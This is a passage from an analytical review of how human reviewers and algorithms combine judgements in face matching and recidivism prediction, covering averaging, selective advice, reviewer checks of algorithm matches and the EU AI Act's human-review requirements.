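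Kokje and colleagues reported that combining one examiner's judgements with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy, but this is a smaller improvement than it sounds. The test had 12 pairs showing the same person and 8 showing different people, which makes 96 combinations of a same-person pair and a different-person pair to rank. The best of the study's four algorithms had an AUC of 0.958, so it already ranked 92 of them correctly, leaving only four mistakes for an examiner to correct.

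In 2025, Phillips and colleagues returned to this test and to an older one, in which 73 people had judged 84 pairs for 30 seconds each. They were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people attending a meeting about facial identification. The researchers averaged each person's ratings with an algorithm's scores and defined the benefit as the AUC of the average minus the AUC of the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was higher.

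On the older test, the benefit of combining a person's judgement with the algorithm's fell as the gap in accuracy between them grew (correlation −0.90). Combinations of two people followed the same pattern (−0.74). The researchers conclude that judgements are worth combining only when the partners are similarly accurate. But adding a person's judgement still tended to improve on the algorithm alone when the person's AUC was up to 0.092 lower, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 could help an algorithm with 0.947. An employer who used only the more accurate of the two would miss that improvement.

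The researchers then compared several ways of organising a whole group. In selective pairing, the algorithm decides alone if the person's accuracy differs from its own by more than a set amount.

| Average AUC | Older test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone paired with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective pairing | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People paired with each other at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
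| People paired with each other in the best way | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| *Cut-off for selective pairing* | *0.092* | *0.188* |

On the older test, pairing everyone with the algorithm raised the average, but 18 of the 73 combinations (25%) scored below the algorithm alone, the worst at 0.874. On the 2018 test, pairing everyone lowered the average below the algorithm's accuracy. Selectively pairing people with the algorithm did best on both tests.

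But the test strongly favoured selective pairing, because the researchers tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one with the highest average on the same data. A cut-off near zero leaves nearly everything to the algorithm, and a very high one pairs everybody, so the best cut-off will do at least about as well as either method. The researchers also measured each person's accuracy on the same faces they used to score the combinations. A fairer trial would choose the partners using one set of faces and score the combinations on another.

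The two cut-offs also differ by a factor of two. An agency that applied the 2018 test's cut-off of 0.188 to the older test would have included many people whose judgements made the algorithm's results worse. On the 2018 test, the lead of 0.975 over 0.958 amounts to fewer than two of the 96 combinations.

The formula for averaging helps to explain the difference between the cut-offs. If ratings follow bell curves, *d′* is √2 × *z*(AUC), and the 41% rule gives the lowest AUC at which a person should still be useful. For the 2018 test, this is 0.76, close to the 0.77 that the researchers found. For the older test, it is 0.75, well below the actual 0.855. Either a correlation of about 0.37 between the errors or a rescaling that gave one partner too much weight would explain that gap.

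Both algorithms are now old. The commercial systems that Jeckeln and colleagues tested made no errors on 20 hard pairs, so averaging could not improve their ranking. A person could still help with pictures bad enough to make such systems fail, but these tests did not use current systems on pictures that bad.

### Partners who make different mistakes

Averaging helps partly because it cancels out momentary slips. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, asked 113 Americans to judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. People did not improve with practice, but the average of a person's own answers was more accurate than a single answer, and averaging three answers was better than averaging two. The paper cites an experiment in which people were right about roughly 90% of pairs on each of three days, but got only 75% to 80% right on all three, because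 they made different mistakes each day.

Averaging the answers of different people helped more than averaging one person's repeated answers. Someone who misjudges a pair of faces because of an unusual haircut will probably misjudge it again, while another person may not notice the hair. In a second experiment spread over three weeks, waiting longer between attempts did not help.

An algorithm always gives the same two photographs the same score, so running it again doesn't improve accuracy. Combining its score with another judgement can help only if that judgement is made in a different way. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gives some reason to expect that people can provide such judgements. In an international test for forensic laboratories, examiners, super-recognisers and neural networks were about equally accurate but reached their answers differently. Super-recognisers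 decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards "same person", while examiners worked slowly, had no such leaning and moderated their confidence.

Those differences in style also affect an average, because a very confident rating moves it further than a cautious one. A super-recogniser would therefore influence the combined answer more than an equally accurate examiner, and would push it towards "same". An agency could correct for this by adjusting each person's ratings for how they use the scale.

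Combining people's judgements might also reduce errors caused by the own-race effect. *Collaboration to improve cross-race face identification* (Cavazos, Jeckeln and O'Toole, 2023) found that it made people substantially more accurate on faces of their own race and of another race. Wang and colleagues' matching experiment measured the sensitivity of Asian and White participants on both kinds of face. The table uses those figures in the formula for averaging to estimate how much a mixed-race pair might help, assuming independent errors.

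| Pair of reviewers | *d′* on Asian faces | *d′* on White faces |
|---|---|---|
| Two White reviewers | 0.75 | 2.05 |
| Two Asian reviewers | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| One of each | 1.18 | 1.85 |

The mixed pair does much better on Asian faces than two White reviewers, but hardly better than an Asian reviewer alone, who had a *d′* of 1.14. Its result is neither the worst nor the best on either kind of face. If reviewers of one race tend to make the same mistakes, mixed pairs would gain more than these figures suggest.

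### Volunteers and COMPAS

COMPAS and untrained volunteers predict reoffending almost equally well, so their predictions should be ideal for averaging if similar accuracy were enough. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tried combining the two using Dressel and Farid's data. They averaged the yes-or-no predictions of the 20 volunteers who had judged each defendant, converted the average to COMPAS's ten-point scale, and tested many ways of blending it with the COMPAS score.

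| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| COMPAS alone | 0.71 |
| Volunteers alone | 0.72 |
| COMPAS or the volunteers, picked at random for each defendant | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| Best blend | 0.74 |
| Whichever of the two was closer to the truth each time | 0.85 |

The best blend was barely better than picking one of the two scores at random, and the margins of error were about ±0.03. If the two scores' errors had been independent, simply averaging the scores would have given an AUC of about 0.79.

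The errors made by COMPAS and the volunteers were far from independent. Each was right about 65% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have misjudged about 12% of defendants, but both misjudged 18.9%. Both relied mainly on age and the number of past offences, so both would usually be wrong about a young man with a long record who did not reoffend. Averaging the judgements of 20 volunteers had also removed most of their individual mistakes, leaving mainly the ones they shared.

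A blend could still have gained from the 32% of defendants on whom the two disagreed. COMPAS alone was right for 16.2% of all defendants, and the volunteers alone were right for 15.9%. But the researchers found little in the records to show which prediction to trust. The defendants only COMPAS got right looked much like those only the volunteers got right, and even the best model built for these cases had an AUC of 0.60, not far from guessing.

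Combining judgements has more potential in face matching, since two separate judgements may rest on different parts of the evidence in the photographs. For predicting reoffending, Tan and colleagues suggest that a risk score might be better combined with the judgements of court judges, who have other information, than with those of volunteers. That depends on the judges using the information well, and most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic study did not.

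### When a person checks only the matches

Many agencies have a reviewer check each match the algorithm reports, instead of averaging the two judgements or making a shared decision. The match stands only if the reviewer also says "same". This can remove false matches but can't recover true matches the algorithm missed, and every true match the reviewer rejects is a new error.

The 801 reviewers tested by Edakoth and colleagues caught most of the false matches they saw, but fewer at stricter thresholds. The researchers sorted the false matches into three ranges. Pairs in the most lenient range passed a threshold that lets through one pair of strangers in 1,000 but failed one that lets through one in 10,000. Each further range was ten times stricter. The table applies the reviewers' error rates to a million comparisons between strangers. The error rate for the middle range is calculated from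 the paper's *d′* and *c*.

| Range | False matches | Share that reviewers accepted | False matches left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| Middle | 90 | about 10% | 9 |
| Strict | 9 | 21% | 2 |

A stricter threshold makes each remaining false match harder to catch but leaves far fewer of them. In the paper's results, detection fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, so the share of false matches that reviewers missed more than doubled. The paper's discussion instead states that detection itself fell by more than half.

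The reviewers' success also depended on the algorithm. In the strict range, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. An agency choosing between two equally accurate products could therefore get a noticeably safer system by testing which product's mistakes its staff catch more often, as Edakoth and colleagues recommend.

However, the reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches, so they would have turned away a third of the people whom the algorithm had correctly recognised. These were the true matches with the lowest scores, and most of the pairs in the test showed different people, which may have made reviewers more suspicious. The photographs were all of passport quality, and reviewers of security footage would probably do worse on both matching and non-matching pairs.

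### Advice on request or after a disagreement

An agency that wants a person to make the final decision can still keep their first judgement independent by showing the advice only afterwards. Kokje and colleagues tried three versions of this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, with advice that was right for 92.5% of face pairs. Participants knew that the advice could be wrong but not how often, and the best-performing tenth earned a bonus.

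In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the algorithm's answer by pressing a key. They did so for 27% of pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it. They tended to follow advice more when they had asked for it, as one would expect if they asked when unsure. They avoided some wrong advice by not asking, but also missed some correct advice.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the algorithm's verdict and could ask for its similarity score. They asked for the score on 20% of the pairs with wrong verdicts and 12% of those with right ones, so they had some sense of where the mistakes were. But those who asked often already doubted the verdict. Seeing the score did not persuade them to accept the verdict when it was right, and overall accuracy did not improve.

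In the most promising version, each of 86 participants answered first, saw the algorithm's verdict only if it contradicted that answer, and then answered again. The table compares this with showing the verdict from the start. The accuracy in the first column is calculated from the errors.

| Share of all pairs | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
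| Person gave the same wrong answer as the algorithm | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Person was right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The 93.2% is slightly above the algorithm's 92.5%, but the advantage over always showing the verdict was not statistically significant. Before any advice, people were right about 88% of pairs. When the algorithm contradicted them, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. They distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better than people did in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, where the figures were about 50% and 40%. When people kept their own answer against the algorithm's, they were right 54% of the time, just above the 50% they needed to be more accurate than the algorithm.

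However, a system that reacts only to disagreement cannot catch mistakes that the person and the algorithm share. On 1.9% of pairs, both independently made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. These pairs account for most of the 2.8% in the table, and they become more common the more a person's errors overlap with the algorithm's.

### Advice only when it should help

A more ambitious system would show advice only when the advice is predicted to improve the person's answer. Noti and Chen built one for predictions of whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They trained a model to identify when a risk score would have been closer to the outcome than the person's own prediction, using 6,250 predictions that people had made without advice in an earlier experiment. In the new experiment, participants first gave their own estimate. The model then used the case, the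 score and that estimate to determine whether to show the score.

In the experiment, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants. The table uses the same scoring rule as Green and Chen's experiment, so higher scores are better.

| When participants saw the risk score | Average score | Times they copied it exactly, when it differed from their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| For every defendant | 0.770 | 31% |
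| For defendants chosen at random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was closer to the actual outcome | 0.825 | 72% |
| *The algorithm alone* | *about 0.80* | – |

Selective advice worked better than constant advice even though participants saw the score for only 37% of defendants. They also took advice much more seriously when it was rare, even if it appeared at random, so they were not simply recognising that it was shown when it was most useful. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though their design could not rule out other causes.

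Selective advice also preserved more of people's own judgement. Participants without advice estimated 0% for about one defendant in ten, and those estimates were unusually accurate. The algorithm never produced a 0%, and people who saw its score every time almost stopped giving one. People with selective advice gave as many 0% estimates as people without advice. If people are useful because they judge differently from the algorithm, constant advice may slowly remove that difference.

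Noti and Chen describe people given selective advice as roughly equal to the algorithm. They scored lower than the algorithm on the measure in the table but higher on a simpler one, which subtracts the size of the error without squaring it. The simpler measure is a poor test of forecasts because it rewards overconfidence. For a defendant with a 30% risk, an estimate of 0% scores 0.70 on average, while an accurate estimate of 30% scores 0.58. About a third of the defendants in the data violated their release terms, so answering 0% every time would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group, including the one whose advice depended on the actual outcomes (0.65).

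Better models may also fall far short of the result in the row with 0.825, which Noti and Chen treat as an upper limit on what such models could achieve. If a person estimates 20% and the score is 40%, the score is closer to the truth only if the defendant did violate the terms. Showing the score therefore reveals the outcome, which no real system could know.

The same logic may explain how the trained model helped. Most defendants kept to their terms, so the lower of two estimates was usually closer to the outcome. A model could do well by mostly showing scores lower than the person's estimate. The errors fit this explanation. With 30% as the dividing line, selective advice produced fewer false positives than constant advice (23% against 38%) but more false negatives (51% against 42%). The gain may therefore have come more from correcting people's tendency to overestimate risk than from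 helping them tell risky defendants from safe ones.

A court that adopted selective advice would have to consider whether a system may withhold a forecast from a judge because the judge is predicted to do better without it. A defendant might reasonably object if the judge never saw their low score.

### Rules that require human review

Laws that require human review mostly do not specify how well the reviewer must perform. The European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, and it names automation bias as a danger. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed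 postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A second reviewer could catch many of the false matches that the first accepts. If each reviewer accepted 21% of false matches, as in the strict range of the test by Edakoth and colleagues, and their errors were independent, both would accept only about 4%. But both would also accept only 45% of the true matches, and if the same pairs of strangers looked alike to both reviewers, they would let through more than 4% of the false ones. Judging the faces before learning the algorithm's answer would help to keep the reviewers' errors independent, but the Act does not require it. Edakoth and colleagues also point out that the international standards for testing biometric systems, the ISO/IEC 19795 series, do not cover how many of an algorithm's mistakes its reviewers catch.
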